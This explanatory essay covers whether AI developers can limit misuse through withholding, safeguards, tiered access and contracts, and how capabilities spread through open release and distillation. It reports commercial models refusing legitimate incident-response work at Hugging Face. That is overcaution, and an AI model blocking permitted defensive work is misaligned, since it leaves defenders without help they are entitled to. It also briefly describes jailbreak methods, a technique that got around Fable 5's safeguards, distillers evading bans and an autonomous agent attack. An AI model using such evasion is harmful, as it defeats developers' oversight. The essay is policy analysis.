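# Can AI developers control how their models are used? Withholding, copying and open release

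## The argument that developers have little leverage

A company that trains an artificial intelligence (AI) model decides who may use it and on what terms. It can keep the model to itself, sell access over the internet, or publish it for anyone to copy. That decision affects misuse, meaning the deliberate use of a model to do harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping to make a biological weapon. A common objection is that the effect is very small, because other companies will soon build, copy or give away whatever one company holds back. People raise this objection against developers who withhold models, governments that want to restrict open publication, and proposals to slow AI development.

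### Weights and release options

The core of a trained model is its weights, a very large set of numbers, learned in training, that determine how the model turns an input such as a question into an output. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model and alter it. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with contributions from more than 100 experts. Copying the finished weights costs no more than copying any other large file.

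A hosted model runs only on the servers of its developer or a partner. Users reach it through a website, an app or an API (an application programming interface, which lets other software send requests) and receive only its answers, so the developer can monitor use, refuse requests and close accounts. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the developer doesn't publish the training data and code. People run it on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor them, and can fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples they choose. Many people call such models "open source", but Bengio and colleagues point out that most don't meet the usual standard for that term. Meta's Llama models, for instance, come with a restrictive licence and without the training code.

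Between secrecy and full publication lie several intermediate options, which Bengio and colleagues arrange roughly as follows.

| Level of access | What users can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; only the developer uses the model | Flamingo (Google) |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one particular app or website | Midjourney v7 (Midjourney) |
| API access | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
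| API access with fine-tuning | Also adapt the model to their needs, through the developer's service | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Open weights | Download the model and run it on their own computers | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 (DeepSeek) |
| Weights, data and code | Also download the training code and data, sometimes under licence limits | BLOOM (BigScience) |

A developer can also decide who gets access to a model and when. It may admit vetted researchers before the public, or release a model in stages, as OpenAI did with its text generator GPT-2 in 2019. It may give selected defenders a head start, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it offered Claude Mythos to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing. "Withholding" means either not releasing a model or giving it only to selected users.

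Many of the models in dispute are dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful ends, often through the same skill. US policy defines the term more narrowly. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report from NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, takes its definition from a 2023 executive order. The order defines a dual-use foundation model as a large general-purpose model that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public safety, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Its examples include helping non-experts make chemical or biological weapons and automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against those uses, so the test is what the model can do without them.

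### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The harmful use of a model needs the same skill as a legitimate use, so a developer cannot take away the one and keep the other.
2. Other people can soon obtain that skill without the developer's help.
3. Once any developer publishes the weights of a comparable model, no developer's controls bind the people who download it.
4. One developer's refusal to release a model therefore changes little.

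Cybersecurity offers the clearest case of a skill that both attackers and defenders use. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, apparently after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. Defenders do that every day, but an attacker could use the same list of flaws to choose targets. Attack and defence overlap less in other cybersecurity tasks. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), a mathematical treatment of release decisions, notes that one model may replace another for finding flaws but not for carrying out an intrusion unaided or for deploying patches. A withheld model may therefore have substitutes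 for only some tasks.

The premise that others will soon obtain the skill rests largely on falling costs. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, distinguishes two things a policy might try to control, the frontier, meaning the best model at any given time, and a fixed level of capability (Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*). The frontier grows ever more expensive to reach, but a fixed level becomes cheap to reproduce once somebody has reached it. The ability to help a novice attack a power grid is a fixed level, so a malicious group only has to reach a point that the leading companies passed some time ago. Building a model is only one way to do that. Commey also lists theft and leaks of weights, access bought through intermediaries, releases by foreign or competing developers, and distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger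 one.

Nobody can undo an open release. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues regard that as a real barrier to casual misusers, but determined people can still find copies that others have stored or posted elsewhere. Open release also reduces the leverage of developers that had no part in it. If one developer refuses a request, the user can switch to another developer's downloadable model, provided that model can do the job.

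Together, the premises amount to the claim that a single developer is not a choke point. A choke point is a stage that misuse must pass through and that few enough parties control for restrictions there to work. Enriched uranium is one for nuclear weapons. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck, since the core techniques are widely known. Even if they are right about developers, someone else in the supply chain might still be a choke point. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of published weights but maintains that export controls can still work at the right points.

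To get from its premises to "changes little", the argument relies on a claim about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. NTIA counts a risk from open weights as marginal only if it is greater than the risk from closed models, from other technologies and from weights already in circulation. A release can be unwise even if its marginal risk is low. NTIA warns against publishing an unsafe model merely because equally unsafe ones exist, and Bengio and colleagues add that small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

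### Prevention, delay and selection

"Changes little" is vague, and people who argue about leverage often run together three separate conclusions:

- *No prevention.* A developer cannot stop the misuse from ever happening.
- *No delay.* A developer cannot postpone it.
- *No selection.* A developer cannot influence who is able to commit it.

The premises give real support only to the conclusion about prevention. If others will eventually obtain the skill, withholding it cannot keep it from the world permanently. But withholding could still delay the skill's spread and limit who has it.

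A worked example shows the difference between preventing misuse, delaying it and influencing who can commit it. Suppose a developer has a model that finds software flaws and allows only supervised use on its own servers. Commey treats the wait for an adequate substitute as random, with a constant rate λ per year, so the chance of having one within *t* years is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). For sophisticated adversaries, meaning states, organised groups and companies with the means to look for substitutes, Commey's baseline rate is 0.95, which gives an average wait of about 1.05 years. Such an adversary has a 94 per cent chance of having a substitute within three years, so the developer has prevented little misuse over that period. The chance within six months is only 38 per cent, so the developer has imposed a delay. Commey gives opportunistic misusers, who act only if a model is cheap and easy to reach,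 a rate close to zero. They remain shut out even after the adversary has a substitute, so the developer has influenced who can commit the misuse.

These rates are illustrative, not measured, and the example favors the developer by keeping the opportunist's rate near zero, which would last only until somebody publishes an equivalent model that is easy to use. Selection often just means that some people wait longer than others, with well-equipped users waiting a year and casual users waiting until a free version appears. It can also delay the wrong people. Commey gives the many scattered defenders of ordinary software a rate of 0.70, or an average wait of about 1.43 years, which is longer than the adversary's.

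Project Glasswing, whose terms barred Chinese and Russian firms, is the clearest sign outside the model that a developer can choose who gets an advantage. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) reports that firms with access roughly doubled the number of latent flaws they removed from their software, relative to the excluded firms. The developer was choosing among defenders, however, and the result doesn't show how many attackers the restriction kept out.

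Several people who make this argument claim only that developers cannot prevent a capability from spreading. *Model Panic*, published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, perhaps puts this most plainly. It says the question for policy is whether gating a model controls the capability or "only controls who can use it easily". Even the second would give developers considerable influence, because they would be selecting who can use the capability easily. Kapoor and Narayanan think that restrictions can gain a few months at most, but they allow that a pause for testing before release could give defenders useful time if governments ran it well. The Next Web, a technology news site, took a harder line in July 2026, arguing that restricting a capable model removes the capability from "the people who follow the rules". If that is right, developers do influence who holds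 a capability, but their restrictions favour people who break the rules.

### Who makes the argument and who resists it

Open-model advocates use the argument to defend the right to publish weights. Their broadest joint statement is the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), whose signatories include Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia. The signatories admit that developers cannot control weights after release. They also assume that attackers will have advanced AI, and conclude that defenders need comparable models. Lambert and Xu (2026), in *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, and Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, separately oppose restrictions on open models. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, questions the other side's motives. He and other critics suspect that safety rules for open models would entrench the largest companies, according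 to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

Toner, Kapoor and Narayanan criticize non-proliferation, the policy of keeping dangerous AI capabilities from spreading. All three take misuse seriously and would put most of the effort into making society harder to attack. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* also objects to gated releases themselves, arguing that they concentrate power in the companies that control access.

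Opponents of a slowdown apply the same reasoning to countries, arguing that if American developers stop, Chinese developers will not. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September 2026, saying that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes the same view of AI as a contest with China. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said that the biggest AI risk for the United States was China getting ahead (Seth (2026), in *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Because this argument is about losing a race rather than about crime, evidence about how quickly criminals find substitutes does not settle it.

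On the other side, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) argued early and in full that some models will be too risky to publish, at least at first. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang go further and call for a lasting non-proliferation regime; Toner wrote her essay in reply to them. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a middle position and proposes tiers of openness that depend on demonstrated safety. Two days before Trump's refusal, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, and Elon Musk had asked the industry to slow down. Willison (2026) records that 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including some of their staff, had already signed a statement titled *Pacing the Frontier* in July.

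The camps have shifted. OpenAI signed the open-weights letter within days of the Axios report that had placed it beside Anthropic, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) then described Anthropic as the only frontier lab to decline. Anthropic itself has made two statements that seem at odds but are compatible if substitutes differ from task to task. In June it protested that the capability behind the government's order was "widely available from other models", which is the substitute argument. That complaint concerned the discovery of a few minor software flaws, which several models could manage. In July Amodei, writing for Anthropic, opposed a ban on open-weight models but asked for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and for tighter limits on chip sales to China and on distillation. His worries included help with pandemic-level viruses.

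## The controls a developer has over its own users

A developer that hosts its own model can check who its users are, train the model to refuse certain requests, screen inputs and outputs, close accounts and switch the model off. But it has to guess at a user's purpose, and it cannot track what happens to an answer after it leaves the server.

### From sign-up to answer

A developer that hosts a model can require an email address, phone number, payment card or identity document at sign-up. These checks make it harder to open accounts in bulk and give the developer identifiers it can ban. They do little against a person who uses stolen details or buys access through a reseller. If someone asks the model to find security flaws in a program, even their real name reveals almost nothing about what they plan to do with the results.

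The new user also accepts a usage policy, which lists what the developer forbids. Honest users can learn the limits from it, and breaking it gives the developer grounds for closing an account, but the policy does not block anything by itself.

The request then reaches a model that the developer has trained to decline certain requests. *Preventing AI Misuse*, a guide Clifford wrote for the research institute GovAI when GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model, describes the usual method. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of how to respond to irresponsible requests, or have people or other models score its answers. OpenAI reduced GPT-4's rule-breaking responses by 82 per cent and spent six months on safety work before release. Users still found jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, within 24 hours. Some jailbreaks of that period involved switching to another language, and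 others presented the request as part of a play script.

Developers therefore add classifiers, separate programs that score the user's input, the model's output or both, and block whatever looks harmful. A user who tricks the model still has to get past the classifier. These defences have improved considerably since GPT-4. In the system card (the safety report published with the release) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged its cybersecurity safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. The technique behind the US government's order of June 2026 did break them. When Fable 5 came back on 1 July, it had a new classifier that blocked this technique in over 99 per cent of cases, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. That figure covers only one known technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier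 will block new ones.

When misuse is rare enough, most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks are harmless. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and the classifier catches 99 per cent of malicious requests while wrongly blocking 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it blocks 99 of the 100 malicious ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 9 per cent of the blocked requests are malicious. Loosening the classifier would block fewer harmless requests but let more misuse through, and tightening it would do the reverse.

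In account monitoring, a developer reviews many requests from the same account. Clifford describes a system that warns users who keep triggering the filters, then restricts their access or bans them. Monitoring can catch a pattern that no single message reveals, such as an account that asks about the layout of a company's network, then about flaws in its software, then about how to hide traffic. It works less well if the user splits the job between several accounts or several companies' models, because each developer sees only its own share. The number of accounts a developer bans is weak evidence of how much misuse it prevents, because the count leaves out undetected misuse and some banned users return under another name.

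As a last resort, the developer can withdraw the model. Anthropic made Mythos 5 unavailable after the June order and later restored access for some US organisations with the government's approval, according to notices on its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page. But withdrawal cuts off all users, including, in this case, partners Anthropic had already vetted.

If the model does answer, the developer doesn't know whether the user will repair the flaws or exploit them. The rest of the conversation may hold clues, but an attacker can easily claim to own the software.

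### One model with two levels of access

Because a request is poor evidence of intent, a developer may prefer to examine the person making it. Anthropic took this approach with Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November 2026. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, so Anthropic offers it to everyone. Organisations that do defensive security work or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through one of two verification programmes. Both models cost the same, so vetting rather than price separates the two groups of users.

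The safeguards seem to reduce performance on ordinary work only slightly. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 75.3 per cent, and Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened. For cybersecurity tests, Anthropic lists only the Mythos score, such as 89.6 per cent on one that involves rediscovering known software flaws, so readers can't tell from the published figures how much of Mythos's cybersecurity skill is available to an ordinary Fable user.

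Developers still need to monitor users they have vetted. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos users' data for 30 days to check for misuse. It is also preparing a system to run automated checks on prompts and answers stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that is ready, some security customers whose existing agreements bar Anthropic from retaining their data can keep those agreements for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic is relying heavily on its initial vetting of these customers, because it will have no stored record to review if one of them later misuses the model.

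Tiered access is a form of selection, and it has gaps. An employee of a vetted organisation may misuse the model or lose a password, and a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software may never apply. Because the two models share weights, anyone who fully defeats Fable's safeguards has something close to Mythos, so the public tier's safeguards matter as much as the vetting does.

### The cost to legitimate users

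Safeguards that can't detect a user's intent will sometimes block the people they are supposed to protect. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the model-hosting site. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company's staff wanted to use AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, so that they could reconstruct the timeline, trace the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys. This required submitting large volumes of genuine attack commands and malicious code. The commercial models they tried first blocked the requests, because the providers' safeguards could not tell an incident responder from an attacker. Fortune (2026) identified those models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

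The responders switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines. They finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. Running the model themselves also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials on their systems. Hugging Face advises other defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready on their own infrastructure before an incident.

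The case is good evidence that blanket safeguards can obstruct urgent defensive work. It also shows how quickly a user with a good substitute can get around a refusal, at least for analysing logs. It does not show that hosted safeguards are useless against attackers, and Hugging Face explicitly declined to draw a conclusion against them. The company did not know at the time which model had powered the attack. OpenAI later disclosed that its own models had, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, then unreleased model, so the attack did not involve a criminal customer getting past the safeguards on a public service. The case did not test tiered access either, since the refusals came from models with their general safeguards in place. Hugging Face is also unusually well equipped, and many victims of an attack would have neither the hardware nor the staff to run a large model themselves.

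The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a milder version of the problem in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to give the agency suitable access, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

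Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, call this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". They divide misuse into three stages: somebody gains a capability, uses it to do harm, and then faces the consequences. Restrictions at the first stage tend to affect whole classes of use, so they prefer to limit the harm or punish the offender where that is enough. They think restricting capabilities makes most sense where the harm would be severe, other measures work poorly alone, or the developer can target the restriction narrowly. The harm from helping with a biological weapon would easily be severe enough. The Hugging Face refusals show how hard it can be to target restrictions narrowly in cybersecurity.

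Developers can adjust the balance after release. In August 2026, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). The size of the cut suggests Anthropic had concluded that most of the blocks were stopping harmless work. The next version, Fable 5.1, would also let users search source code for vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's system card. That task is close to the one that prompted the government's order in June.

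### Control by contract

A developer can forbid uses that it can't technically prevent. How much this helps depends on whether the developer can detect breaches and act on them, which it often can when the model runs on its own servers.

A licence for open weights can contain the same prohibitions, but the publisher has far fewer ways to enforce them because it cannot see what licensees do. It would have to discover a breach, identify the person responsible and take that person to court, and ending the licence would not delete their copy of the weights. Such terms can still influence a large company with assets and a reputation to protect, but an anonymous criminal can ignore them at little risk.

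A developer may also be unable to supervise a closed model if the customer runs it. Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security users, is an example. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic only hands the model to the Defense Department or a main contractor. Anthropic cannot see the Department's prompts, and it cannot access, alter or shut down the model after delivery. A monitoring tool scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic has no access to the scores. The limits on how the Department uses the model are therefore purely contractual.

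### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Those contractual limits became the subject of a public dispute in 2026. The Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, had been using Claude since 2024 under a looser usage policy than the one for commercial customers. The policy allowed uses such as foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

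In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Department switch suppliers.

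Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it. He added that the Department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company.

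OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Department that same day. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines, including the two uses Anthropic had refused to permit. But OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording and relied on other protections to enforce its red lines. The table compares the limits Anthropic insisted on, and the way it supplied Claude Gov, with OpenAI's published terms.

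| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Most restrictions dropped, two kept | All lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law, regulation or Department policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of US persons, consistent with applicable law |
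| Where the model runs | On systems that Anthropic cannot access | Only in the cloud, with safeguards that OpenAI runs |
| How the developer checks | No direct view of use | Its own classifiers and security-cleared staff |

Anthropic's written limits were broader than OpenAI's, but Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. OpenAI's weapons clause forbids little that law or policy doesn't already forbid, but OpenAI kept more means of detecting a breach. OpenAI also says its contract locks in today's legal standards even if the rules later change. The published wording only partly supports this. It cites a Pentagon directive by date for the testing of autonomous systems, but the sentence on human control refers only to "Department policy". If the Department relaxed that policy, it and OpenAI could disagree about which version applied.

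OpenAI's deal partly supports the substitute argument, since the Department still had a leading model for classified work after Anthropic refused. But the Department did not treat suppliers as interchangeable. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of its designation, a senior Pentagon official was still emailing Amodei about draft terms, writing that they were "very close". In April, officials were discussing how to use Claude Mythos, which several agencies reportedly began to deploy. A supplier with an unusually capable model evidently keeps some bargaining power even after the customer has found another supplier.

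The government had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the cases had different outcomes. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in California, set aside the designation under the narrower law, which covers the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a fair hearing and had no authority to bar contractors from all dealings with the company. She also accepted that the Department may choose any supplier it likes.

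On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under a broader procurement law by two votes to one. The majority held that the broader law does not require a bad motive. In its view the Department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI. Anthropic had pointed out that it has no remote "kill switch". The judges answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Department cannot keep using models "trapped in amber". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives a detailed account of the opinion.

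As that reasoning shows, a developer retains some control over a customer who runs the model independently, because it decides how the next model will behave even though it cannot change the installed copy. This control is weaker than the majority's argument implies, because the Department tests each new Claude model before approving it and could keep the old one for a while. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) defends the Department, arguing that a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about whether a system will work when commanders need it. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the September ruling, thought the law was aimed at deception and sabotage and didn't reach a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic could also have to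 choose between accepting the government's demands and being designated a security threat.

The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work, as Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's warning that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive.

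### The June 2026 memorandum

On 5 June 2026, while the lawsuits were under way, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which made the Department's position general policy for the military and intelligence agencies. According to a summary by Carahsoft, which resells technology to the government, the memorandum's main rule on suppliers is that agencies must ensure, by contract or other means, that no vendor can disable, degrade or modify a system in use without federal knowledge and approval.

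This requirement would change little for a model like Claude Gov, which Anthropic already cannot change after delivery. It could matter more for OpenAI, whose protections depend on running and updating its own classifiers. If those classifiers count as part of the system, OpenAI might need the government's approval to tighten them. The requirement has a reasonable purpose, since a sudden loss of service during a military operation could lead to deaths. But it would limit a developer's ability to respond when it believes the customer has broken the agreement.

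Barbee-Garrett, Crawford and colleagues (2026), lawyers who advise government contractors, read Trump's memorandum as also ordering agencies to end contracts with suppliers that want to restrict government use. An alert from their firm, Crowell & Moring (2026), instead describes the condition as a "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy. On that reading, a developer could lose business over its conduct as well as the terms it proposes.

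The same memorandum calls for agencies to adopt the most advanced models quickly and from multiple vendors, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Buying from several vendors protects an agency if one fails. It also weakens each vendor's bargaining position in a dispute over terms, because the agency would already have a rival's model installed.

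## How a withheld capability reaches other people

After its dispute with Anthropic, the Defense Department could sign with OpenAI instead. People whom every leading developer would refuse as customers, and companies in countries where the developer doesn't sell, need another way to get the capability. They have five main routes, which differ in cost and in what the recipient gets.

| Route | What the recipient gets | What it takes | What slows it |
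|---|---|---|---|
| Independent development | A new model with a similar skill | Chips, data, expert staff, money | Cost, and shortages of chips and staff |
| Open release by a competitor | The competitor's weights | A download, and hardware to run the model | The competitor's decision to publish, and the model's size |
| Distillation | Part of a stronger model's skill | Many answers from that model, a weaker model to train, chips | Account bans, blocked topics, shortages of chips |
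| Leak or theft | The withheld model itself | A copy of the weights, and hardware to run them | The developer's security |
| Access through an intermediary | Use of the model on the developer's servers | Money and a willing reseller | Account bans, and safeguards that still apply |

### Building an equivalent or downloading one

A group that develops its own model has an advantage over the first developer because it already knows that the capability is achievable, and often roughly how to achieve it. In 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, but did not release the weights. BigScience, a collaboration of more than 1,000 researchers coordinated by Hugging Face, then trained BLOOM, which has 176 billion weights, on a French public supercomputer between March and July 2022. French research agencies contributed computing time worth about €3 million. A state or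 a large company could easily afford that. A criminal gang might find the money but would struggle to recruit the researchers.

BigScience published BLOOM's weights, so nobody else had to repeat the work. Someone who waits for a release like that needs no training budget but may still struggle to run the model. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 and recommended at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) to run it, as Commey records. A user without that hardware can use the model through a company that hosts it, but the host can then monitor the user, much as the original developer could.

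A more worrying open release came from Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai. In September 2026 an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits, meaning working attacks on software flaws, without human help. The developer rated the model's skill as comparable to that of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) relayed this finding in a joint report with the House's China committee. The foreword doesn't name the developer or describe its tests, so the comparison is weaker evidence than a published evaluation would be. But the US standards agency NIST separately identified the model as the most capable open-weight model so far at cyber tasks.

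People who rely on open releases cannot control when they happen or whether they continue. According to the committee, some new Chinese licences require large companies to negotiate separate terms with the developer before using a model commercially, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to the country's best models. Such a limit would cut foreign users off from future models but not from the ones they have already downloaded.

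### Distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a strong "teacher" model many questions or tasks, keeps the useful answers and trains a weaker "student" model on them. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described a small example in November 2024. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Reuters found this case in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

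Distillation saves computing power because a team can generate a computationally demanding answer once and reuse it in training. But Reuters notes that it cannot reproduce all of a leading model's capabilities or remove the need for advanced chips. It works best for passing on selected skills.

Leading developers also routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is over companies that distil a rival's model against its terms of use. In February 2026 OpenAI told the House's China committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically collected its models' outputs, according to Just Security, a law and national security journal. OpenAI also warned that copied models often lack the original's safeguards, including those for biology and chemistry, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US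 Models to Gain an Edge*.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published the same month, attributed more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

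Anthropic's later figures were much larger. In June it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to the radio station 93.5 The Lloyd. The two periods overlap, so adding the totals could count some exchanges twice. Better detection could account for part of the increase.

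On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency announced a joint advisory with the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, accusing Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. They called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They alleged that Moonshot had distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5.

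The agencies also disputed DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million, which had persuaded many people that a leading model could be built cheaply. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026), they said the figure left out the cost of data obtained by distillation. If so, it understates what a developer without access to a stronger model would have to spend. The agencies were more cautious about the Chinese state's role, and wrote only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

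The agencies suggested that developers slow distillation by quietly altering the answers they give to suspected distillers. The Next Web objected that developers would sometimes suspect ordinary customers, who would get worse answers and have no way to know.

China rejected the accusations the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength" (ABC News (2026), *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*). The commerce ministry called distillation a common and neutral practice that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese firms (Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). In private talks in July, Chinese officials had made the same defence but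 said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property. A US official told Reuters that they made no concrete commitments.

Public accounts differ on how much distillation has helped Chinese developers catch up. The US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Anthropic's position falls between the two: it has said that Chinese developers' advances depend "in significant part" on American models. Counts of exchanges can't resolve the question because they measure how much material a company collected, not how much its model improved. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the distilled data, but no one outside these companies can run it.

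Kimi K3's uneven performance offers some indirect evidence. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, measured how far models could get in exploiting 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 does well on general tests but averaged only 32.2 per cent on this one. The leading US models, tested with their safeguards against hacking switched off, averaged 76.2 per cent. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude's answers, which would contain little advanced hacking because Anthropic's classifiers block it.

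That explanation is plausible, but a company that had put less effort into hacking skills would show the same gap. If it is right, safeguards against misuse also protect the blocked skills from being distilled, though perhaps only briefly. Anthropic said that the seven Chinese laboratories it caught all targeted its generally available models and not Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Zhipu's model still reportedly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, so its developers probably got much of that skill from somewhere other than Mythos's answers.

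Withholding a model gains its developer more time if Chinese companies depend heavily on distillation, because they will struggle to match a model they cannot query. The delay will be much shorter if they are catching up mainly through their own engineering.

### Leaks, theft and resold access

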